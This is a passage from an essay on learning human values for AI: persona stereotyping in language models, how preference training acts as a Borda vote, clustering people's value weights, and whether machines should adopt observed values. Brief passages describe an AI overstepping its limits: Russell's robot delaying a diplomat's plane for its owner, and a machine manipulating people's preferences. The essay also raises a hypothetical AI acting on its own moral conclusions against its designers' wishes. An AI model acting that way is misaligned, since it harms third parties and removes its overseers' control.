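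Missing information does not explain everything, however. With no information, Qwen2.5-7B had an accuracy of 0.60, the highest of the seven. When given a profile, it could have done as well by ignoring it, but its accuracy dropped to 0.55 and it homogenised 69.4 percent of people. Zhong and colleagues take this as proof that the pursuit of accuracy does not cause homogenisation. The result does at least show that the model used labels badly, but it is less clear that it used them to stereotype, because the shuffling test found a pull towards people's own groups for only three of the six labels. Some of the homogenisation may come from a tendency to give middling answers whoever the person is.

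The exaggerated differences between groups are harder to explain as averaging. A predictor that guessed each group's typical answer would reproduce the real differences, and its figure in the last column would be close to 1. Three models exaggerated the differences by about 40 percent or slightly more, and QwQ-32B by 77 percent, which is stereotyping in the everyday sense. GPT-5.1, at 0.95, did not exaggerate them, so its rate of 80.8 percent is compatible with ordinary averaging.

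In another experiment with a similar result, the researchers added to each person's profile a few true statements about their values, taken from their own survey answers. GPT-5.1's homogenisation rate rose from 81.4 to 93.3 percent, although a good guesser would have used the statements to move away from the group average wherever the person was unusual. This was a preliminary test of one model, and a statement such as "this user strongly values family" describes most people, so it may have carried little information about the individual. Still, the result suggests that adding facts to a profile is not always enough to make a model treat somebody as an individual.

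The argument about guessing also applies to whole societies. Eriksson and colleagues found that when they named a society, the models made the differences between societies less than half as large as they really were. GPT-5's estimates had 49 percent of the true spread, and their average correlation with the survey results was 0.27. If the true spread is 1, the spread of the estimates is s and the correlation is r, then the average squared error, leaving aside any error in the overall level, is

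1 + s² − 2rs,

which is smallest when s = r. GPT-5 should therefore have made societies look even more alike, with a spread of about 0.27. Stretching its estimates to the full spread would have raised the error from 0.98 to 1.46. (This is a rough calculation, because 0.27 and 0.49 are averages over 150 scenarios.) The main fault is that the models were poor at telling which societies accept which behaviour. They did much better on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences there.

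### Speaking for a group

Averaging is a reasonable way to guess one person's answer, but a bad way to represent a group, because it hides disagreement. Some researchers and companies now use language models in place of survey participants, and a hundred simulated members of a group should disagree with one another about as much as a hundred real ones.

Wang and colleagues tested this in the summer of 2023 with four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 identities, among them Black women, Generation Z and people with impaired vision. Participants answered open questions, such as what it is like to be a woman in America today. Some answered for a group they belonged to, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. The models answered each question 100 times for each identity.

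For some identities, the models sounded more like outsiders imitating the group than like its members. On the question about life in America, Wang and colleagues made 24 comparisons for each identity, using six measures of similarity and four models. The answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to the training text, in which writers seldom state their own identity, so a passage that names one is often about the group rather than by a member of it. The effect did not appear when the models judged whether a message was offensive, a task where identity made little difference to the answers.

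Nearly every model also gave less varied answers than people did, for nearly every identity and measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five positions, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to fall into only three. Yao and colleagues later found the same lack of variety when models played members of East Asian communities.

Wang and colleagues blame the training penalty for favouring likely text, and expect the problem to last as long as developers use that penalty. Their explanation seems incomplete, because in the widow example a model that ignored the 30 care homes received more than twice the penalty of one that got the proportions right. Training on raters' preferences is another likely cause, since it can turn 70 percent into 100. It can't be the only cause, because the answers were also flat in a model whose developers had removed moralising and similar responses from its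 training data.

The same problem is easier to measure in newer models. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested five open models on 15 combinations of ethnicity and gender. On survey questions, Llama-3.3-70B gave one answer a probability above 99.9 percent in 88 percent of cases. It was good at finding a group's majority view but gave minority views almost no probability. When the models described themselves as non-binary, Hispanic or Middle Eastern people, the texts tended to be less varied and to rely more on recurring words, such as "heritage" and "faith". Up to a tenth of the texts for Hispanic people were not in English, although every prompt was in English.

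However, how much the models stereotyped depended on how the researchers described the person. Models stereotyped less when the prompt used a name, such as "Ms. Gonzalez", instead of "a Hispanic woman", or when it gave the person's details as answers in an interview. Wang and colleagues had also found that names often helped for Black men and women, though less so for White people. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, was less useful, because GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's. Larger models were not necessarily better. The smallest model that Lutz and colleagues tested, OLMo-2-7B, represented the groups best, while Llama-3.3-70B was among the worst.

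Names can also mislead a model. Lutz and colleagues chose "Jeanbaptiste" as a surname associated with Black Americans, but one of the people a model invented with that surname was a 35-year-old history enthusiast from Paris.

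## Sorting people by their choices and combining values that conflict

A program can also sort people into groups using only their choices. In a Swiss survey, 388 people each chose nine times between two train routes that differed in travel time, price, number of changes and the interval between trains. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) used these choices to find groups of travellers with different priorities. These groups resemble the value-profile groups in the rating experiments, except that the designer names the values in advance and the program calculates how much each one matters to each group.

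### Shared meanings and separate weights

The method separates two things that a single reward function mixes together. One is the grounding, an account of how well each option fits each value, which the whole society is supposed to share. The other is a set of weights for how much a person cares about each value. The weights are positive and add up to 1. A person's score for option e is then

score(e) = w₁A₁(e) + w₂A₂(e) + …,

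where A₁(e) measures how well e fits the first value and w₁ is that value's weight. People with the same weights form a group, or cluster.

Suppose a robot cooks for a house of six tenants, and two values are at stake, helping and thrift. A feast made from fresh ingredients scores 10 for helping and 0 for thrift. A stew of leftovers scores 6 for both. Toast for one scores 0 for helping and 10 for thrift. The robot asks the tenants to compare the dinners in pairs, which gives these rankings:

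| Tenant | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines, Jack and Kofi | feast | stew | toast |
| Lena | stew | feast | toast |
| Max | toast | stew | feast |
| Nora | toast | feast | stew |

With a weight of 0.8 on helping, the feast scores 8 points, the stew 6 and the toast 2, which matches the order Ines, Jack and Kofi chose. A weight of 0.2 gives Max's order.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues compare rankings by their discordance:

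discordance = pairs ranked differently / pairs compared

Lena disagrees with Ines about one pair of dinners in three, so their discordance is 1/3. Three other measures build on this one.

Representativeness is 1 minus the average discordance between each person and their group. If we group Lena with Ines, Jack and Kofi at a weight of 0.8, and Nora with Max at 0.2, Lena and Nora each disagree with their group about one of the three pairs. Representativeness is then 1 − (1/3 + 1/3)/6, or 0.89.

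Conciseness is the smallest discordance between any two groups, so a low value means two groups are nearly the same. Here the two groups disagree about every pair, so conciseness is 1. Giving Lena a group of her own, with a weight of 0.55, raises representativeness to 0.94 but lowers conciseness to 1/3.

Coherence measures agreement about what the values mean. The tenants also state which dinner fits each value better, and coherence is 1 minus the average discordance between their answers and the shared grounding. Everyone agrees about thrift, but Lena thinks the stew is more helpful than the feast because a feast makes people feel indebted to her. Coherence is therefore 1 for thrift and 1 − (1/3)/6, or 0.94, for helping.

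The right number of groups depends on how the designer trades these measures off. The 2025 paper looks for the highest value of

conciseness / (1 − representativeness),

which is 9 for two groups and 6 for three. A follow-up from 2026 looks for the lowest value of

(1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness),

which is 0.056 for two groups and 0.042 for three. So the same six tenants form two groups under one formula and three under the other, although nobody has changed their mind about dinner.

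To find the groups, the program starts with a guess and assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their choices. It then adjusts the weights and the grounding to fit, and repeats both steps. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues adapted this loop from *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024). Because the loop can settle on a poor answer, they also keep several candidate solutions and occasionally add or remove a group at random.

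The program has to learn the grounding and the weights together. If the stew scored 4 on both values instead of 6, each value would still rank the dinners in the same order. But a weight of 0.45 would now produce Nora's ranking, which no weight could produce before, and no weight would produce Lena's.

### Swiss passengers and simulated firefighters

Real people made the train choices, but in a survey rather than on actual journeys. The researchers assumed that three values guided these choices: saving time, saving money and comfort. They defined the values themselves, and nobody asked the travellers what they meant by comfort. A route counted as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. If it was better on only one of these, the program could rank either route as more comfortable. Coherence reached a perfect 1, but this shows only that the program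 learned the researchers' definitions.

With everyone in one group, the learned weights matched 80.7 percent of choices and fell almost entirely on comfort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that the program exploited the 28 percent of cases in which they had left comfort undefined. With three groups, the figure rose to 84.5 percent. On average, about 262 travellers fell into a group that cared mostly about comfort, 88 into one that cared mostly about time and 38 into one that cared mostly about cost. The two most similar groups would have chosen differently about 43 percent of the time. Two groups scored best on the formula, but the researchers chose three because two hardly improved on one.

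The program had no data on why people were travelling, but the groups also differed in trip purpose. Business travellers made up 23 percent of the time group, compared with 9 percent of the whole sample, and shoppers made up 16 percent of the cost group, compared with 8 percent. This is good evidence that the groups are not arbitrary. It also suggests that people's priorities depend partly on the trip, since the same person may pay for speed when travelling for work and look for a cheap fare when going shopping.

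A comparison in the paper's supplement is less encouraging. An ordinary reward model, with no named values and a single function for all 388 people, matched 96.4 percent of choices. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that people's preferences are more complex than a weighted sum of simple values, and present their method as a compromise between accuracy and explanation. But if one function can fit nearly everybody, the three groups may partly reflect the limits of the weighted sum, combined with the fact that each traveller saw different routes. (Some of the 96.4 percent may be memorisation.)

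Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to sequences of actions and learned a policy for each group. All their data were synthetic. In one test, 15 simulated firefighters, with five different sets of weights among them, balanced professionalism (good firefighting practice) against proximity (saving lives at all costs). In the other, 28 simulated drivers, with 14 sets of weights among them, balanced reaching the destination against safety and comfort.

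Representativeness was 0.97 for the firefighters and 0.91 for the car, compared with 0.92 and 0.89 for an existing method not designed to find groups. The program found four or five groups of firefighters, close to the true five, but only four to six groups for the car. In both tests the two most similar groups disagreed about less than 5 percent of pairs, and sometimes two groups with different weights ended up with the same policy. The researchers built the simulated agents to share one grounding and use linear weights, so the tests show that the program can recover such a society when it exists.

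### Three doubtful assumptions

People may disagree about what a value means. In their paper on individual agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of fairness, which can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of work. The train paper concedes that a shared meaning may not exist in multicultural societies, where a designer would most want to compare groups. When Lena has a group of her own, the program gives her a weight of 0.55 on helping, as if she cared almost as much about thrift. But she thinks the stew is the most helpful dinner, so she may care only about helping. If so, the program has treated a disagreement about what helping means as a difference in priorities.

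A value's importance may not be a fixed weight either. Nora dislikes compromises and ranks the stew last because it is one, but no weight on the original scores produces that ranking. Linear weights also can't express an absolute rule, such as never serving spoiled food however much money it saves. The size of the weights depends on the scale of each score. If the robot scored thrift out of 100 instead of 10, it would need a weight of 0.98 on helping, rather than 0.8, to describe the same person. A statement such as "helping makes up 80 percent of her values" therefore means little without the scales.

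The method also needs people who can tell which behaviour fits which value, and who have the patience to do it. In each of the firefighter test's 400 rounds, 11 of the 15 agents compared 300 pairs of trajectories each. Each agent therefore compared about 88,000 pairs on average, giving three answers for each pair. These agents were simulated and could not tire, but the researchers accept that real applications would need to use far fewer questions.

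They accept this drawback because a reward function learned from behaviour alone may identify someone's favourite option without ranking the rest. If Ines orders the feast every night, a robot that only watches her can't tell what to cook when the fresh ingredients run out. A comparison of stew and toast would show which she prefers. In their paper on individual agents, the researchers use comparisons to learn what the values mean and observed behaviour to learn the weights. This division seems sensible, since it leaves only a few numbers to infer from behaviour.

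### One agent for 300 players

Sorting people into groups doesn't settle what a machine should do when it has to act for all of them. Suppose a single cooking agent must serve everyone who played the onion game. The White-trained agent valued the other chef having an onion at 0.08, and the Latino-trained agent at 0.27. Averaged over the players, this gives

(190 × 0.08 + 110 × 0.27) / 300 = 0.15.

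If the group sizes are reversed, to 110 White players and 190 Latino players, the average is 0.20. To give in the donation task, the first agent would accept a 7.5 percent risk of running out of money, and the second would accept a 10 percent risk. The players' values are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from how many people were recruited from each group.

This is an illustration, not a rerun of IRL. An agent trained on everybody's play would fit a new reward function to the combined behaviour, but it would depend on group sizes in a similar way. Chakraborty and colleagues describe the same effect in chatbot training. If η(u) is group u's share of the data and p(u) is the probability that its members prefer one answer to another, a program that ignores the groups learns

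p = Σ η(u) × p(u).

A group's share of the data therefore acts as its share of the vote, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls "the hidden ballot in the loss function". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if the raters are contractors who don't resemble the public, the result doesn't represent society's preferences.

A designer could combine the two groups' values in other ways. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table falsely assumes that every player wants exactly their group's figure.

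| Rule | 190 White, 110 Latino | 110 White, 190 Latino |
|---|---|---|
| Average over players | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Keep the largest gap for any group as small as possible | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Majority vote | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Separate agents | 0.08 and 0.27 | 0.08 and 0.27 |

### Averages and the worst-off group

Unlike a simple vote, averaging accounts for how much people care. But it needs a common scale, and nothing in the data shows that one person's 0.27 means the same as another's. Averaging also ignores how benefits are distributed. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Both answers average 2, but many people would think the first fairer.

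To protect the worst-off group, Chakraborty and colleagues learn a reward function for each group and train the model to raise the lowest group's reward as far as possible. They had found that a single reward function could fail to reflect a minority's preferences at all. In a test with the small language model GPT-2, most of the feedback favoured positive film reviews and a minority favoured short ones. The model learned to write very positive reviews but did not learn to keep them short.

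This protection can leave everyone else worse off. If two players formed a third group that valued the other chef having an onion at 0.9, the figure in the table would rise from 0.175 to 0.49 for all the players. The rule also doesn't protect individuals within a group. In the shared house, with the tenants in two groups, a robot following the rule would make the stew because it scores 6 for both groups, while the feast and the toast each score only 2 for one of them. But Nora, who belongs to the thrift group, likes the stew least of all.

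### Ratings as votes

Chatbot developers who pool their raters' comparisons are using a voting rule, even if they don't intend to. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that preference learning which ignores differences between raters ranks answers by their Borda count. This rule scores an option by how often voters prefer it to the alternatives.

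The reason is the same kind of matching that ends the training loop in maximum-entropy IRL. The program adjusts the reward r(y) of each answer y until the win rates it predicts match the real ones:

average win rate of y = average over z of exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(z))),

where z runs over the other answers. The right-hand side rises with r(y), so an answer with a higher win rate must have a higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited data and a program that can give each answer any reward it likes.

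A Borda count measures how many people prefer something, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college and can mention the Pell Grant, which helps students from poor families in the United States. Suppose 80 percent of its users are well off and find the information a small nuisance, worth −1, while for the other 20 percent it is worth 20. Mentioning the grant is worth 3.2 on average, but 80 percent of comparisons go against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

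A different formula can't always fix this, because the comparisons don't contain the missing information. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank the options correctly by average value from such data, even in unlimited amounts. Halpern and colleagues explain that if each rater makes only one comparison, a population that doesn't care looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing views. Under some conditions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to tell the two populations apart. Response times may also help, since they can indicate how strongly someone feels.

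Borda counts also depend on which other answers are on the list. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B. If the list then gains a paraphrase of B that everyone finds slightly worse than B, A still wins 60 percent of its comparisons, but B wins 40 percent against A and 100 percent against the paraphrase, an average of 70 percent. B now ranks first, although nobody's opinion of it has improved. This is a practical concern because language models produce many paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but someone has to decide what counts as a near-copy.

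Raters could exploit the same weakness. If a useless answer replaced the paraphrase, honest raters would give A an average win rate of 80 percent and B 70 percent. But if the 40 supporters of B pretended to prefer the useless answer to A, A would fall to 60 percent and B would win.

Real reward models can do worse than a Borda count. They calculate rewards from features, so they can't adjust each answer's reward separately. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model can rank B above A even when every rater prefers A, because getting that comparison wrong lets it fit others better.

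Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one, so that disagreement stays visible. They tried this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, then tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer to the safe one in 25 percent of cases. A model that learned a range and judged each answer by the bottom of it did so in 13 percent, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 percent. Judging by the bottom of the range nearly gives a veto to whoever objects most. That works well for dangerous requests, but on a question of taste or politics it would favour answers that offend no one.

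### Majorities that go in circles

Another option is to choose whatever a majority prefers in each direct comparison, but these majority preferences can be circular. If one tenant ranks the dinners feast, stew, toast, another ranks them stew, toast, feast, and a third ranks them toast, feast, stew, then two out of three prefer the feast to the stew, the stew to the toast and the toast to the feast. This is called a Condorcet cycle, and it can occur even when each person's ranking is consistent. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that, when people can have any preferences at all, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of raters grows. That can't hold for short lists, because with three answers and completely random rankings, even a very large group produces a cycle only about 9 percent of the time. Cycles are also rarer when opinions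 have some structure. If all the tenants used linear weights with the original scores, no one would rank the stew last, and the dinners could not form a cycle.

A machine can respond to a cycle by choosing at random. A maximal lottery sets the probabilities so that no other option, or mixture of options, would beat it on average. For the three tenants, it picks each dinner a third of the time. Halpern and colleagues report that, for reliable raters, this rule has the best worst-case guarantee that anonymous comparisons allow, and that its worst-case loss of welfare is at most about half that of a Borda count. The drawback is that two people who ask the same question may get different answers. The rule also doesn't help outvoted minorities. If one option beats every other by a majority, the lottery picks it every time, so the students from poor families still don't hear about the grant.

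### Different policies for different people

Separate policies avoid the compromise. The 2026 method of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues produces one policy for each group, and a new user could make a few comparisons to find out which suits them. Halpern and colleagues' alternative doesn't assign anyone to a group. It fits a small set of reward functions so that the share of functions scoring one answer above another matches the share of people who prefer that answer. The machine can then show several answers side by side, or let the user choose among the policies.

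Dividing people into more groups leaves less data for learning each group's policy, and a person placed in the wrong group gets a policy based on other people's values. Halpern and colleagues also warn that a separate policy for each individual may narrow the information people receive and reinforce what they already believe. Separate policies work only where people can have different outcomes. An app can suggest the fast train to one passenger and the cheap one to another, but the railway has to run one timetable for both.

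## Whether a machine should adopt the values it observes

An app that suggests the fast train to some passengers and the cheap one to others gives each group what it wants without harming anyone. But suppose a letting agency trains a program on the past decisions of its landlords, who have often rejected applicants with foreign surnames whose income and references were as good as anyone else's. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) might recover the landlords' priorities accurately, and a program that acted on those priorities would keep rejecting such applicants.

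The record shows what the landlords did, but not that they were right to do it, or even that they approve of it. Some of them may sincerely believe that they look only at income, and would be ashamed to see the figures. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, describe research on this kind of lapse, known as bounded ethicality, in which unconscious influences such as ordinary prejudice lead people to act against their own moral beliefs. Other landlords may approve of what they do. In that case the program has learned their values correctly, but the designer still has to decide whether it should act on them.

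### From "is" to "ought"

The word "values" can mean what people find desirable, or it can mean ethical principles that someone could defend. Kim and colleagues argue that observation can establish only what people find desirable. Premises that only describe the world can't validly support a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. Even if few people are honest, for example, it doesn't follow that dishonesty is ethical. Philosophers often call this mistake the naturalistic fallacy, a name that *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) traces to G. E. Moore in 1903. The standard example in AI is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter to learn conversation from users there. Some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, Tay replied in kind, and Microsoft shut it down.

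Adding the premise "machines ought to have our values" makes the argument valid. Kim and colleagues accept this but ask what justifies the premise. In an earlier version of the argument, *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) called the premise unacceptable on its face because most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery.

Designers can avoid the worst results by choosing whom the machine watches. Kim and colleagues describe a robotic wheelchair that observed pedestrians and learned to keep to the right. On a crowded New York street, it might have learned to jostle. But a designer who picks a street where people are polite has already applied an ethical principle, and might as well state and defend it. The Moral Machine experiment on self-driving cars left race and ethnicity out of its scenarios. That was probably wise,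 but it was an ethical choice by the researchers, so the results may not show preferences that some of the public hold.

The objection doesn't apply to IRL as a way of measuring what people want. Saying that a player acts as if giving were worth 0.17 describes the player without recommending anything. The step from "is" to "ought" comes when somebody builds a machine to maximise the learned reward. Oliveira and colleagues take that step by analogy with children. The analogy makes it plausible that a machine could absorb a culture's values, but it doesn't show why a machine should.

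Inverse reinforcement learning contains assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative. These assumptions help a program work out what a landlord wants, but they don't establish whether the program should adopt the landlord's values, because a landlord can want something wrong without making any mistake about how to get it.

Kim and colleagues propose a smaller role for observation. The designer starts from principles of moral philosophy, and each principle implies a factual claim that must be true for a plan to count as ethical. One principle, generalization, roughly requires that a plan would still work if everyone with the same reasons followed it. A tenant's plan to use other people's milk because shopping is a nuisance fails this test if enough tenants dislike shopping, since there would soon be no milk to take. A robot can estimate how many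 tenants dislike shopping by watching them, but that number bears on whether the plan is ethical only because of the principle.

Kim and colleagues explain only briefly why they chose their principles, and people disagree about those too. A designer could also start from an ethical premise that isn't on their list, such as that people should decide matters that concern only themselves. If that premise is right, observing what a tenant likes for dinner gives a robot a reason to cook it. So the objection shows that a designer needs at least one ethical premise and ought to state it, but not that following people's wishes is the wrong premise.

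### The case for adapting to a culture

"We shouldn't hard code a universal set of values into AI systems," Rao said in the University of Washington release, "because many cultures have their own values." The world has no agreed moral code, and any code that designers write will reflect the assumptions of the place where they wrote it, much as chatbots' default answers lean towards self-expression. A machine that learns from the people around it would at least reflect the assumptions of those who have to live with it.

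A machine that adopts the values it observes could also keep up as those values change. Oliveira and colleagues describe culture as a cycle in which people absorb values and reshape them, and they hope for machines that keep learning after deployment. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that chatbot training, by contrast, fixes the raters' preferences when they are collected, so the finished model keeps relying on them while its users and the world change.

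The case for adopting observed values is very good for conventions. A wheelchair that keeps right in one country should keep left in another if people there expect it to and would otherwise bump into it. The local habit changes what the machine ought to do because one should not get in people's way, a principle hardly anyone would dispute. Much of courtesy works like this. Local habit has much less bearing on whether a machine should turn someone away for having a foreign surname.

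However, disagreement between cultures alone doesn't show that no view is better than another. Concluding from it that machines should adapt is itself a step from "is" to "ought". "Follow the local culture" is also a universal rule, and many communities would reject it because they believe that some of their values apply to everyone. Requiring machines to adapt therefore still imposes a rule on those communities, though it imposes less than a detailed code would.

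### Dissent, prejudice and moral change

People in a community don't all act alike. If 30 of the agency's 100 landlords always reject applicants with foreign surnames and the other 70 never do, a program that copies the average will reject 30 percent of these applicants, including some on behalf of landlords who would be appalled. IRL can make this worse. When a program fits one reward function to a whole group, the noisy-choice model can only treat people who want something different as pursuing the group's aims and making mistakes.

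Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that a machine could absorb a group's prejudices, and they cite research showing that children acquire implicit racial biases by observing adults. A machine that learned the same way would probably acquire them too.

A machine that mirrors a group may also slow the group's moral change, especially if it learns partly from its own decisions. Suppose the share of landlords who treat all applicants alike rises by 4 percentage points a year. A program that copies what the landlords did last year will always be 4 points behind them. Now suppose that the program makes a fraction f of all letting decisions in the town, and that it learns from last year's complete record, its own decisions included. If the gap between the landlords and the program settles at d points, then

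d = 4 + f × d,

because the program inherits a year's delay and also a share of its own earlier gap. Rearranging gives

d = 4 / (1 − f).

If the program makes half of the decisions, it ends up 8 points, or two years, behind; if it makes nine in ten, it ends up 40 points, or ten years, behind. The designer could leave the program's decisions out of the data, but the landlords may still follow what the program does when they make their own.

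A written code that nobody revised would fall even further behind. But lawmakers can write rules that are ahead of most people's behaviour, as they often have with laws against discrimination, while a program that copies behaviour can only follow it. The cultural cycle that Oliveira and colleagues describe depends on people who look at how everyone behaves and decide to behave differently, and a machine trained to reproduce the average reinforces existing practice instead.

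### What a filter has to know

Oliveira and colleagues suggest monitoring what the machine learns from and what it does, to block anything discriminatory or contrary to the law or principles of the society where it operates. They didn't build or test such filters.

A filter on the input would have to remove prejudiced decisions from the landlords' records. A single refusal doesn't reveal its motive, so the filter would have to compare applicants who were alike in every respect that ought to matter. Somebody has to decide which respects those are. Income presumably counts and surname doesn't, but people argue about whether a landlord may prefer applicants with permanent jobs, or without children.

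Filtering a program's output doesn't change the aim it has learned. If the filter stops it from using surnames but it still aims to reject the same people, it may use their previous addresses instead. Either kind of filter can also remove something useful. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* proposes filtering out human feedback that could encourage spite in a machine, but warns that machines without spite might be easier for others to exploit. It doesn't consider that risk a good enough reason to keep the spite.

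A filter's standard can't come from the same observations, or the filter would approve of whatever was common. Someone therefore has to specify the standard explicitly, although the case for learning values from observation began by rejecting explicit specification. Basing the filter on local law reduces this problem, since a society's laws at least come from its own institutions. But where prejudice is widespread, the law may be prejudiced too, and the filter will then be weakest where it is most needed. An outside standard such as international human rights would catch more, but it would also be a fixed value from elsewhere, which Rao wanted to avoid.

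Kim and colleagues raise a further difficulty about designs in which written rules limit what a machine learns through IRL. If the machine learns moral norms within those limits, the gap between "is" and "ought" returns, and if it learns only facts, facts alone don't determine what it should do. This objection seems too strict, because a designer can add the principle that local custom should settle whatever the rules leave open, and can defend that principle on the grounds that people ought to have a say in how machines treat them.

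A machine that filters the values it observes does not get all its values from observation. A narrower and more sensible approach is to rule out some conduct with explicit principles and have the machine use observation to choose among the many ways of behaving that are left. For example, local custom can reasonably settle whether an agent shares 14 or 24 onions for every hundred soups, because neither amount wrongs anybody.

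### Serving people without sharing their values

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, argues that a machine should not adopt the values it learns. A robot that watches Russell's morning routine should learn that he wants coffee, but it should not come to want coffee itself. A robot in a vegetarian household learns not to cook meat there, but it would still cook meat for the neighbours if they borrowed it for a dinner party. Its only goal is to help people get what they prefer, as in cooperative IRL.

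The agents in the cooking game instead took a player's place and acted on the players' inferred reward function as their own. If a machine of the kind Russell describes had watched the same game, it would treat the 0.08 or the 0.27 as part of the players' values rather than its own, and try to help them.

Russell uses the distinction to answer the worry about bad examples, noting that criminologists study criminals without becoming criminals. If an official takes bribes because a low salary won't pay for the children's university education, a machine that observes this will learn that the official badly wants the children to do well. It can then look for ways to help that hurt nobody. Similarly, some of the landlords may reject foreign applicants out of a mistaken fear of unpaid rent, and the machine could suggest insurance.

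But a criminologist doesn't work for the criminals, while Russell's machine works for the people it studies. If a landlord simply dislikes foreigners, a machine that screens applicants to suit that landlord will discriminate, whether or not it has "adopted" the dislike. The distinction between learning a value and adopting it protects against harm that people do as a means to something else, but not against harm that they want for its own sake.

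The machine has to give weight to everyone its actions affect, because obeying the law on its owner's behalf would not be enough. Russell imagines a robot whose owner is due to meet a secretary-general on the evening of the owner's wedding anniversary. The robot resolves the conflict by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Holding the owner liable would only give such a robot a reason to avoid detection, and banning particular tricks would lead it to look for others.

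That still leaves the question of what to do with malice. Russell illustrates it with two people, Alice and Bob, whose own well-being is a and b. Each also gives some weight to the other's, as in the formula of Villin and Dimitrakakis, so Alice's satisfaction is a + c₁b and Bob's is b + c₂a. A machine that maximises the sum is maximising

(1 + c₂)a + (1 + c₁)b.

If Alice and Bob don't care about each other, the machine weighs their well-being equally. If Alice dislikes Bob (c₁ = −0.5), the machine gives his well-being half its normal weight. If she hates him (c₁ = −2), the weight becomes −1, and the machine scores higher by making Bob worse off. The formula also rewards selfishness. If Bob cares about Alice (c₂ = 0.5) and she cares nothing for him, her well-being counts for 1.5 and his for 1. Russell accepts that this may look unfair, but says that in this model Bob is content with the outcome.

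For malice, Russell turns to the economist John Harsanyi, who proposed ignoring any preference for other people's suffering. Raising c₁ to zero makes Bob count fully again. Russell calls this a reasonable place for designers to put a "(cautious) thumb on the scales". Caution is needed because envy and pride have the same mathematical form as malice and are much more common. They are also hard to separate from affection. If Alice behaves as though c₁ were 0.1, she may care slightly about Bob, or she may care a good deal (0.6) and also envy him (−0.5). Removing the envy would raise Bob's weight from 1.1 to 1.6 in the second case and leave it unchanged in the first, and her behaviour may not show which case is true. Russell adds that such feelings may be essential to people's self-esteem, so a machine that ignored them might serve people badly.

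Ignoring malice is also a moral rule that nobody derived from observed preferences. Russell relies on another in a reply that Gardels reports in *Human-Compatible AI*. If someone's religion requires killing you, Russell says, your right to life wins "every time". Adding up preferences doesn't guarantee that. If a thousand believers each gained 1 from the killing and the victim lost 500, the sum would favour the believers. The rule against the killing has to come from outside the sum, just as a filter's definition of discrimination has to come from outside the landlords' records.

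*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a short paper in which Russell restates the approach, lists among its open problems how to handle the preferences of evil individuals and how to stop machines from changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. A machine that learns from people's behaviour can also influence that behaviour. For example, a program that advises a landlord could satisfy the landlord more easily by leading him to want whatever it recommends.

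### Principles that people could agree on

If observation can't supply all of a machine's principles, somebody must choose the rest. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that because moral beliefs vary widely, designers should look for fair principles that people with different beliefs could endorse on reflection. In his view, they don't need to identify the true morality first.

Gabriel considers several ways to find such principles. Different traditions may already support the same principle for their own reasons, and human rights are the obvious candidate. Designers could also ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society. A landlord who might turn out to be the applicant, with any surname, would be unlikely to choose a rule that decides applications by surname. People could also vote or combine their views in some other way, though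 such procedures have their own difficulties.

One reply is that agreement matters less than truth. *Against Coercion* (2026) considers what would follow if moral realism were correct, so that moral facts existed regardless of what anyone believed. A machine that was a genuine moral agent might then discover those facts, much as it might verify a mathematical proof, and would act on them whether or not its designers liked the result. This is possible, but people would still need some agreement. Those who disagree about morality would also disagree about whether the machine was right, and they would need fair terms for deciding what to let it do in the meantime.

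The more practical worry is that principles everyone can accept may be too vague to use. Most people would agree that a letting agency shouldn't discriminate unfairly, but they would disagree about whether refusing students is unfair. Some people would also reject the method. A believer who thinks scripture settles a question has little reason to care what they would have chosen without knowing their own faith. Gabriel's approach is still arguably better than its rivals here, since that believer would have even less say if the machine followed its designer's private code or the majority's habits. Vague principles are also less of a problem if they mainly set limits and local custom decides what happens within them.

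### Standards for a role

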